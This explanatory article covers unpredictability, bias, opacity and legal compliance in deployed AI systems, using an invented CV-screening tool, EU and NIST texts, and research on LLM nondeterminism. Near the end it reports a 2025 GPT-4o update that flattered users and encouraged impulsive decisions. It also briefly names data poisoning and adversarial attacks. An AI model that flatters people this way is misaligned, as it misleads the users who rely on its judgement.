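# Unpredictability, Training-Data Bias, Opacity and Regulatory Compliance in AI Systems

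## What the four challenges are

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, grade exams, flag tax returns for inspection and help doctors read scans. The same four difficulties often appear in standards, laws and company guidance on such uses. Unpredictability means that people cannot always foresee what an AI system will do. Training-data bias means that a system can learn from its training data to put a group of people at a disadvantage. Opacity means that the people who use a system, or who are subject to its decisions, often cannot find out how it reached those decisions. Regulatory compliance is a difficulty because an organisation may struggle to obey the law when it uses AI, or to show that it is doing so.

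All four challenges arise in deployed systems. A deployed system is an AI model together with the software, instructions, settings and people through which an organisation uses it. The model is the part that learned from data, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the text of a CV, into an output, such as a score. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audits CV screening by four large language models (LLMs, models trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). It treats readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including the wording of the instructions and the list of people who may grant exceptions. A good result for a model on its own is therefore weak evidence that the system an employer builds around it is ready for use.

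### An invented CV-screening tool

A hypothetical case makes the four challenges easier to compare. An employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications, 600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. Each is a protected group, meaning that its members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. The employer has bought a screening tool from a software company. The software company is the provider, the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on others. The provider made the tool by further training a general-purpose LLM on CVs from earlier hiring rounds. The tool gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews those who score above a cut-off.

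The employer and the tool are invented, but real employers work in much the same way, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a system that searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and then scores or ranks it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while the system may reject low scorers before any recruiter has looked at them. A large part of the appeal for employers is help with the volume of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* includes the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

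### The path of one decision

Before anyone applies, the provider collects training data, in this case the CVs of earlier applicants, each with a record of whether a manager invited that person to interview. If those managers turned down people from group B more often than equally qualified people from group A, the records contain that pattern alongside the useful ones, and it can introduce training-data bias. Gaps and errors in the records can also cause this bias. Some employers use a general-purpose LLM without extra training on CVs. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this, though business secrecy means there are no reliable figures. The training data is then whatever text the AI company gathered, and the employer has probably never seen it.

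Training turns the records into a model. Software runs each past CV through the model, compares the output with the manager's decision, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the next output slightly closer. The patterns the finished model follows are spread across a vast number of parameters rather than written down as rules such as "ten points for a relevant degree", which makes the model opaque. Training also makes the model unpredictable, because it fits the model to the CVs in the records, and the provider can often learn how it will score a very different CV only by trying one.

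Before the tool can process a real application, someone has to configure it, which for an LLM means writing a standing instruction and choosing a few settings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested fourteen models for racial bias, used a simple instruction that told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, for each candidate. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero. At that setting the model always chooses the most likely next word, so in principle the same CV gets the same answer every time. Roy and colleagues also used temperature zero, but they ran every CV through each model twenty times to allow for answers that differ between runs.

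The layout of a prompt can matter as much as the model's settings. When Roy and colleagues presented two CVs and asked for the better one, all four models picked the stronger CV more often if it came second. Two of the models chose the weaker CV more often than the stronger one when the weaker one came second. Even a recruiter who knew the model well would have had little reason to expect this without testing the order of the CVs, so configuration is another source of unpredictability.

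The model then returns its output, say a score of 64. Castleman and colleagues set two conditions for a valid screening result. Qualifications relevant to the job must influence it (criterion validity), and irrelevant traits, such as race or an unrelated hobby, must not (discriminant validity). How well an employer can check this depends partly on the form of the output. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, for a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the original CV an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked the same model only whether to shortlist or reject the candidate, it shortlisted both versions of the CV every time.

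A score has no consequence until the employer sets a cut-off. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own shortlist-or-reject verdicts. They found 53 and 56 for two of the models and 73 for the other two. A score of 64 would therefore lead to an interview under two of the models and a rejection under the other two. An employer who switches models but keeps the same cut-off may change who gets an interview without noticing. Applying a cut-off can also turn bias in the scores into a gap between selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. Such a gap can put the employer in breach of discrimination law, so setting a cut-off raises a compliance question.

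Finally, people may rely too heavily on the result, a tendency called automation bias. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. People can also adopt a tool's biases. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

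On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and that more deliberation made the outcomes fairer still. A manager who glances at each of the reds for a second is not deliberating, so simply having a person at the end of the process is weak protection.

### Unpredictability

A widely used definition of predictability comes from ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report that two international standards bodies issued in 2020. India later adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report defines predictability as people's capacity "to infer the next actions of an AI system" in the setting where it operates. Unpredictability is the degree to which people lack that capacity, so it depends on the person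 as well as the machine. A recruiter who has used the CV tool for a year may foresee its scores far better than a newcomer can.

Predictability is different from consistency, which means giving the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions. The CV tool could give one CV a score of 64 every time, and the recruiter might still be unable to predict the next CV's score. A predictable system can also be a bad one, such as a tool that rejects all applicants over the age of fifty.

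The technical report adds that people can trust a system if they can infer what it will do, even when they cannot explain why it does it. A recruiter might learn from experience that a two-year gap in employment lowers a score by about ten points, and be right nearly every time, without knowing the reason. Conversely, an engineer with access to every parameter of the model can trace each calculation that produced a score, but may still be unable to tell what a new score will be without running the model. Unpredictability and opacity are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

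### Statistical bias and unfair bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion of a result. In a 2022 publication on bias in AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. Unfair bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group of people without good justification. Training-data bias is unfair bias that a system has learned from its data.

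Statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. If the CV tool added five points to every score, it would be statistically biased, but the order of the applicants would stay the same and no group would be disadvantaged. If the provider instead trained the tool to predict which applicants the old managers would have invited, and it did so with no systematic error, it would be statistically unbiased. But if those managers favoured group A, the tool would be unfair to group B because it accurately reproduced their preference.

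This is why a provider cannot answer a discrimination complaint by pointing to a low error rate. One also has to ask what the tool predicts and whether that target was fair. NIST similarly warns that the statistical view does not cover all the risks of biased AI. For example, NIST says this view leaves out disadvantages that arise in institutions without conscious prejudice, because the majority follows existing rules and norms.

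### Opacity

Opacity is the inability of a given person to find out how or why a system reached its decision. It varies from person to person, even for the same decision. A rejected applicant may know only that they were rejected. The recruiter can see the score of 64 and the cut-off, but not what went into the score. The provider's engineer can inspect the parameters, but these contain no written reasons for the decision. Part of this opacity comes from technical complexity, and the rest from undisclosed data and working practices.

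Deployers often know less about their AI systems than outsiders assume. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching text on data protection law, points out that a company selling an AI model may withhold details from its own customers for fear that they will copy it. Those customers can then be answerable for outcomes they have little means to understand or control. A tool that prints a reason next to each score solves this problem only if the printed reason is what actually produced the score, a quality researchers call faithfulness.

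### Compliance

Unpredictability, bias and opacity are properties of a deployed system. Their extent may vary with the person or group concerned, but a researcher can study them without referring to the law. Compliance depends on the system, the organisation and the rules that apply, so a change in any of these can change whether the system complies. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore advises against judging an AI system's compliance separately from how it is used. Under European data protection law, the organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, and the complexity of the technology does not excuse it from this duty.

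Under UK data protection law, the rules that apply to an AI tool can depend heavily on how the organisation uses it. Special safeguards apply when a decision has a significant effect on someone and no human has been meaningfully involved in it. For the red, amber and green candidates, the ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the rejection of the reds, so those rejections count as solely automated decisions. A green candidate whose answers the manager has properly weighed is in a different legal position, although the tool, the employer and the hiring round are the same. The ICO does not consider the outcome of a simple yes-or-no filter a "decision" at all, such as when software removes an applicant who has no right to work in the UK, because the software only enforces a fixed rule.

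An organisation can use an automated tool every day and still misread its own legal position. The *Introduction* to the ICO's report on automated hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, says that the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025. Most of those it spoke to thought it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. The figure is not an estimate for employers in general, because the ICO picked employers that already seemed likely to use these tools and relied on voluntary conversations rather than an audit. It is still good evidence that employers can make this mistake.

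The rules can change even when an organisation keeps using the same system in the same way. Until 5 February 2026, UK law prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind unless one of three conditions applied, such as the person's explicit consent. The law now allows them on almost any lawful basis, provided that the organisation applies the safeguards, with tighter limits remaining for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer that had those safeguards in place but met none of the three conditions could have been in breach on 4 February and compliant a day later without changing its tool, cut-off or managers.

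## Why governance documents list the four together

A regulator who suspects that a CV-screening tool discriminates has to find out how the tool treated applicants. Three official documents from 2020 explain, from different starting points, why this is harder with AI than with older software, and together they cover all four challenges.

### How the list took shape

The earliest is the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission, the EU body that proposes new laws, published in February 2020 to consult the public on future rules. The Commission wrote that opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour "may make it hard to verify compliance" with EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It treated bias separately, as one of the harms those laws exist to prevent. On this account, opacity and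 unpredictability make bias harder for inspectors to detect. The Commission accepted that human decision-makers are biased too, but warned that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, without the social controls that restrain human behaviour.

ISO/IEC TR 24028, the technical report on trustworthiness, followed in May 2020. It groups the problems by their technical cause. In the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the chapter on weaknesses in AI systems links many of them to machine learning, and names dependence on data, opaque models and unpredictability as examples. It adds that the use of data can lead to biased results. Bias, unpredictability and opaqueness then have consecutive clauses. Compliance is left to the next chapter, on remedies, under a heading about how organisations use AI.

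The Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions* (21 October 2020) links opacity, bias and unpredictability to law enforcement in a single sentence. It lists "opacity, complexity, bias, a certain degree of unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour" as challenges to address in order to make automated systems compatible with fundamental rights and legal rules easier to enforce. The document therefore treats these challenges as obstacles to the goal of compliance.

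The Council never adopted the text as its own position because member states disagreed over wording unrelated to AI. One state objected to the term "gender equality", arguing that neither the EU treaties nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the word "gender". Other states refused to drop the term, so the presidency issued the conclusions in its own name. It recorded that 26 delegations supported the text or did not object to it, and that all delegations agreed with its core elements.

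In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, now the EU's main law on AI. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* repeats the October list almost word for word. Its main text calls the source "Conclusions", and only a footnote identifies them as the presidency's. A few pages later, it lists opacity, complexity, dependency on data and autonomous behaviour instead. This second list omits unpredictability and replaces bias with dependency on data. Both the October conclusions and the second list present their items as examples, with "such as" and "e.g.", so the drafters probably did not intend a fixed classification.

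### The argument in three steps

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff document that accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, gives the fullest account of why these features belong together. It traces the problems that the Act was supposed to solve to five characteristics of AI systems: opacity, complexity, unpredictability combined with continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour, and dependence on data. Together with the White Paper, it argues that the way AI systems learn creates a need for new legal duties.

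The argument starts with learned behaviour, which nobody writes down and so nobody can check by reading. If a programmer wrote a rule that deducts five points for a career break, an inspector could find that line in the code and ask whether it puts women at a disadvantage. The CV tool may have learned the same deduction without any such line. The European Commission cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, for the view that the correlations inside a neural network, the type of model behind today's LLMs, are too complex for a person to follow. This step applies only to AI systems that learn, and in 2021 the Commission's staff believed that most AI systems still ran on rules written by programmers.

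Instead of reading the tool, an inspector could test it by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's group and comparing the scores. Unpredictability limits what such a test can prove, because the result may not hold for a very different CV. Some systems also keep learning while in use. The Commission warned that these systems may change their behaviour in unforeseen ways, so an earlier test may be poor evidence about later decisions.

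As a result, authorities and affected people may be unable to show that anyone broke a rule. The European Commission made this point about both discrimination and accidents. Someone injured by a self-driving car may have to prove that the car had a defect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, without access to the evidence. On its current *AI Act* web page, the Commission applies the same reasoning to hiring. If nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it may be difficult to assess whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged an applicant.

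In the invented case, a rejected applicant from group B cannot see how the tool scored anyone else. The employer can compare the two groups' selection rates but cannot tell from a gap alone whether qualifications or group membership produced it. The provider also cannot point to a written rule to prove that its tool is fair. The Impact Assessment lists legal uncertainty for companies among the consequences of AI's special characteristics.

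The last step is a case for new duties. In the White Paper the Commission proposed that providers of high-risk systems, those used for purposes such as hiring where mistakes can do serious harm, should keep several kinds of record:

- what data they used to train and test the system, and how they selected it
- in some cases, the data itself
- how they programmed, trained and tested the system, including what they did to avoid discrimination

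These records would let an authority trace and check a suspect decision. The Commission also hoped that the duty to keep them would make companies think about the rules earlier. The presidency of the Council of the European Union supported requirements on documentation, testing and accountability for the same reason. The AI Act later made such duties binding.

Records provide only part of the evidence that a written rule would. An inspector can use a log to establish which version of the CV tool scored an application, on what day, and that the score was 64. The inspector can also learn from documentation that most of the successful CVs in the training data came from group A. But to learn why this CV scored 64, the inspector would still need to run tests or find a reliable explanation, although good records make both easier.

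Changing the burden of proof is another possible response to missing evidence, besides new record-keeping duties. The White Paper asked for views on whether to do this in national liability law, so that victims of AI-related damage would have less to prove. That would help a claimant even if the system remained opaque. The first two steps of the argument support addressing the lack of evidence, but they do not establish which remedy is best.

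### How well the argument fits each challenge

The Impact Assessment links opacity and complexity directly to the difficulty of detecting and proving breaches of the law. The main concern it raises about unpredictability is that systems which change over time can create new risks that existing law does not adequately address. The concern about dependence on data is that systems can reinforce existing bias and produce discriminatory results.

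The shared reason therefore fits opacity best. It also fits unpredictability, mainly because unpredictable behaviour weakens the evidence from tests. It fits bias least well, because bias does not by itself make compliance hard to verify. If a biased tool's rules were written in readable code, it might be easy to prove the tool unlawful. Bias belongs with the others because it can itself breach regulations and because opacity helps it go unnoticed. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) supports this reading, noting that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is.

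In its account, the Commission was arguing for a law it wanted to pass. According to the European Commission's memorandum, its own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave a negative opinion on the Impact Assessment after a meeting in December 2020, and a positive one in March 2021 after substantial revision. The reasoning is still plausible, and each step can be checked. How often authorities fail to prove a breach because a system is opaque is a separate, empirical question.

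### How other frameworks divide the subject

Three widely cited frameworks use longer lists. A 52-member expert group that the Commission set up in 2018 published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The OECD adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. NIST, the US standards institute, worked with more than 240 organisations over 18 months to develop its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table matches each of the four challenges to its nearest equivalents.

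| Challenge | EU expert group | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe |
| Training-data bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Opacity | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
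| Regulatory compliance | Accountability (in part) | Accountability; rule of law (both in part) | Accountable and transparent (in part) |
| No close equivalent among the four | Human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental wellbeing | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing | Secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced |

The four items are obstacles, whereas all three frameworks list goals. None has a separate heading for legal compliance. The closest match is accountability, which is broader because an organisation can be answerable for a decision that no law forbids.

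The history of the expert group's list helps explain why the Commission concentrated on opacity and related problems. In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on the seven requirements. According to the European Commission, they said that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. A short list that stresses opacity helps lawmakers see that gap, but an organisation that wants to manage all its risks needs the expert group's longer list.

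NIST emphasizes conflicts between goals more than the Commission does. An employer might have to choose between a more accurate model and one that people can interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST therefore warns that working on each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy. It is revising the framework and had not released the new version as of August 2026. According to a draft outline, its planned guide for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, will still use the existing characteristics.

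Supervisors of a single industry may divide the subject more finely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework with sixteen components. Compliance, privacy, cybersecurity, testing and transparency are separate components, but none is named for bias or unpredictability. Most of the headings describe controls that a bank should have in place, such as performance monitoring and internal audit, which suits a framework used for inspecting banks.

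The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks by how the harm comes about. The groups are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the wide adoption of AI across society. The January 2025 edition places bias among the malfunctions, together with unreliable behaviour and loss of human control over AI. Opacity is not a risk category, since it is not a harm in itself, but the report discusses it as a reason the other risks are hard to manage. This arrangement suits a government that wants to know what could happen, but the list of four is more useful to someone who has to establish whether a particular system has already gone wrong.

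### Objections to the list

A flat list of the four mixes three properties of a system with a duty that falls on an organisation, which can mislead. A company might treat compliance as a fourth technical fault and give it to the engineers, who cannot decide which laws apply. The documents of 2020 mostly avoid this confusion by presenting compliance as something that the other problems make harder. But compliance problems also have causes of their own. Some UK employers were mistaken about whether the rules on automated decisions applied to them, and a perfectly transparent tool would not have prevented that mistake. Keeping compliance on the list is still useful in practice, as long as readers remember that it is a different kind of item.

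A more serious complaint concerns what the list leaves out. The White Paper explicitly excludes measures against the criminal misuse of AI. Security and privacy are missing from the four as well, even though ISO/IEC TR 24028 gives each a clause of its own, directly before the one on bias. The security clause in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes three kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns
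- adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that the model misjudges it
- model stealing, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy

According to the privacy clause, AI can also infer sensitive facts from harmless-looking data, or identify people in data with the names removed. An employer that addressed only the four challenges could have a fair and well-documented CV tool that leaked the details of all 1,000 applicants.

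The short list is a poor substitute for a full risk assessment, even for someone who cares only about fairness, because security problems overlap with the problems on the list. Someone who poisons the records of past hiring decisions can create a bias against group B, and the model's opacity would help to hide it. Defenders of the list can reply that it covers difficulties in checking what a system does in ordinary use, and that security and privacy have long had their own specialists and laws. That is a good reason to leave out criminal misuse, where the system may behave exactly as its maker intended, but a weaker reason to leave out security.

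The third complaint is that such lists are too vague to act on. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of principles from around the world. Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73, followed by fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed widely on what these words meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice, so two documents can list the same principle and still differ on what an organisation should do.

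*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that broad principles would have much less effect in AI development than in medicine. Principles can guide doctors because the profession has a common aim in the patient's health, a long history of shared norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold its members to account. In Mittelstadt's view, AI development lacked all of these. In the Impact Assessment, the European Commission similarly argued that the people affected cannot enforce voluntary principles, and that no outside body has the power to check whether a company respects them.

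Binding law can address the lack of enforcement, but it does not necessarily remove the vagueness. The phrase "a certain degree of unpredictability" sets no level at which unpredictability becomes unacceptable. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and accepts that an organisation can analyse a trade-off and still not know how to resolve it. An employer who reads that its CV tool should be fair still has to decide how to measure fairness and how large a gap between the two groups is acceptable.

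The Commission's 2021 proposal put general requirements in the law and left much of the technical detail to standards. A provider could follow a standard or use current engineering and scientific knowledge to find its own way to meet a requirement. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but two providers of CV tools could measure fairness differently and both believe they had complied, unless a standard or court ruling specified which measure to use.

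## Why deployed AI systems behave unpredictably

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called decoding picks one token. Some of the variation users notice comes from this choice. The rest comes from the hardware, the wording of the request, the model's training, changes in the outside world or the provider's updates. These causes need different remedies, and an employer that has dealt with one can still run into another.

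### Random choice of words

Decoders often pick the next token by a weighted random draw, and the temperature setting determines how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, give the standard formula. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

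where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the CV tool also writes a comment for the recruiter and has so far written "The candidate's experience is". For simplicity, assume only three words can follow: "relevant" with a score of 2, "limited" with 1 and "outdated" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. The probability of "relevant" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 66.5%. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top word, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

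| Temperature | "relevant" | "limited" | "outdated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the tool would write "limited" or "outdated" about one time in three. The model bases each new word on the text so far, so the rest of the comment tends to fit the word already chosen. Two recruiters could therefore read quite different comments on the same CV.

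Unpredictability matters more in an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. In an invented example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent can look up an order, pass the case to a person, ask a question or deny the request. With the scores they chose, the chance of a denial is 0.1% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2.

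Developers tolerate this randomness partly because text can become repetitive when the decoder always takes the top token. The randomness is also the easiest cause of unpredictability to remove. An algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the employer can get the same draws by reusing the seed, if everything else stays the same. The employer can also set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw. Software usually handles zero as a special case because the formula divides by the temperature.

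### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but an LLM performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

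The order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users in batches. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the scores. The change usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens have almost the same top score, it can switch which one is chosen, and the text may differ from that point on.

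Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified this dependence on load as the main reason for variation at temperature zero. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

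*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disagreed and showed that a chip repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. According to the lab, the full batch of requests determines the server's output, but a user cannot see what other users are sending.

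The effect can be large, whatever sets the order. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a tiny difference has more chances to affect the answer.

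Besides load, calculations stored from earlier requests can also affect a result. Servers save time by storing calculations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tasks, with requests sent one at a time to rule out the influence of batches. Repeated runs matched exactly without reuse, but with it, one 7-billion-parameter model took a different course from the freshly calculated version in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% when the model's parameters were compressed to four bits each, a common way to save memory. In a related test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An employer that checks only average accuracy would miss this variation, which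 could decide whether an applicant gets an interview.

Borderline applicants are the most likely to get inconsistent answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but does affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the CV tool answers yes or no, a clearly unqualified applicant should get the same answer every time, but an applicant for whom "yes" has a probability of 50.1% might not.

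Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two widely used programs for running LLMs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents an optional setting and warns that it may reduce performance. The problem persists because such modes are optional, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes it in ordinary use. An employer that uses the model through a provider's online service usually cannot control the setting.

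### Sensitivity to rewording

Two requests can mean the same thing to a person and still be different sequences of tokens, so the model performs a different calculation on each. Training teaches it that many phrasings are equivalent, but does not guarantee the same answer to all of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that handles only one of these correctly is of little use to real customers.

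Even punctuation and spacing in a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the prompt's format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to today's best systems. But Roy and colleagues found that more recent models also react to details that should not matter, such as the order of two CVs.

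A change of language can have a similar effect. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask seven AI chatbots and search tools common election questions. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported that when the questions about voting were in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Wording may not be the only reason, since a question in Spanish can also lead a search tool to different web pages.

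The employer has to vary the wording of a request to find this problem, because repeating the same request does not reveal it. The CV tool might give an applicant who "managed five people" the same score twenty times, and consistently give a different score to an otherwise identical applicant who "led a team of five".

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Many models can fit the same training examples about equally well but disagree about an unfamiliar case, and those examples do not provide enough information to tell which model is right. If the CV tool was trained on applicants with conventional careers, its score for someone who spent ten years in the army may be close to a guess, even though the score looks as precise as any other.

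The world can also change after training. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes a model that the University of Michigan Hospital used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, the model began to raise false alarms even though its software was the same, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

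A related problem arises when an organisation uses a general-purpose LLM for a narrow local task. New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to advise businesses on the city's rules. In *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), Lecher reported that the chatbot wrongly told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. Some of this advice would be correct in other parts of the United States, so the model may have drawn on text about places with different laws, though Lecher's tests did not establish the cause.

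Voting rules and deadlines vary by place and change between elections. In the October sample from Innovating for the Public Good, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The systems cited web pages, so old training data cannot explain all the errors. Some may come from outdated pages or from misreading current ones.

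NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had obtained comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a model can behave differently in a different deployed system, but the website results weaken it here.

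*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covers an earlier study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure also counts answers that were only incomplete, so it is not directly comparable with the 13.9%. Even a modest error rate can affect many people. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's website and apps on Election Day were about elections or voting.

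One remedy is to rely less on what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a partnership with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies voting information, to display reliable details when people ask about registration or polling places. This helps with questions that the developer has anticipated, but it would not help with the unusual CV.

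### Changes made by the provider

A provider's update can change how an AI system behaves even when customers use it in the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's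 release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model. OpenAI did not foresee the effect of its own change, even though it had built the system and had full access to it.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim must rest on results for the exact configuration in use. If anyone changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, the affected parts need new tests. Retesting is hard for an employer that does not know when its provider has made a change. Some providers let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which postpones the problem until the provider retires that version.

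### Unintended generalisation from training

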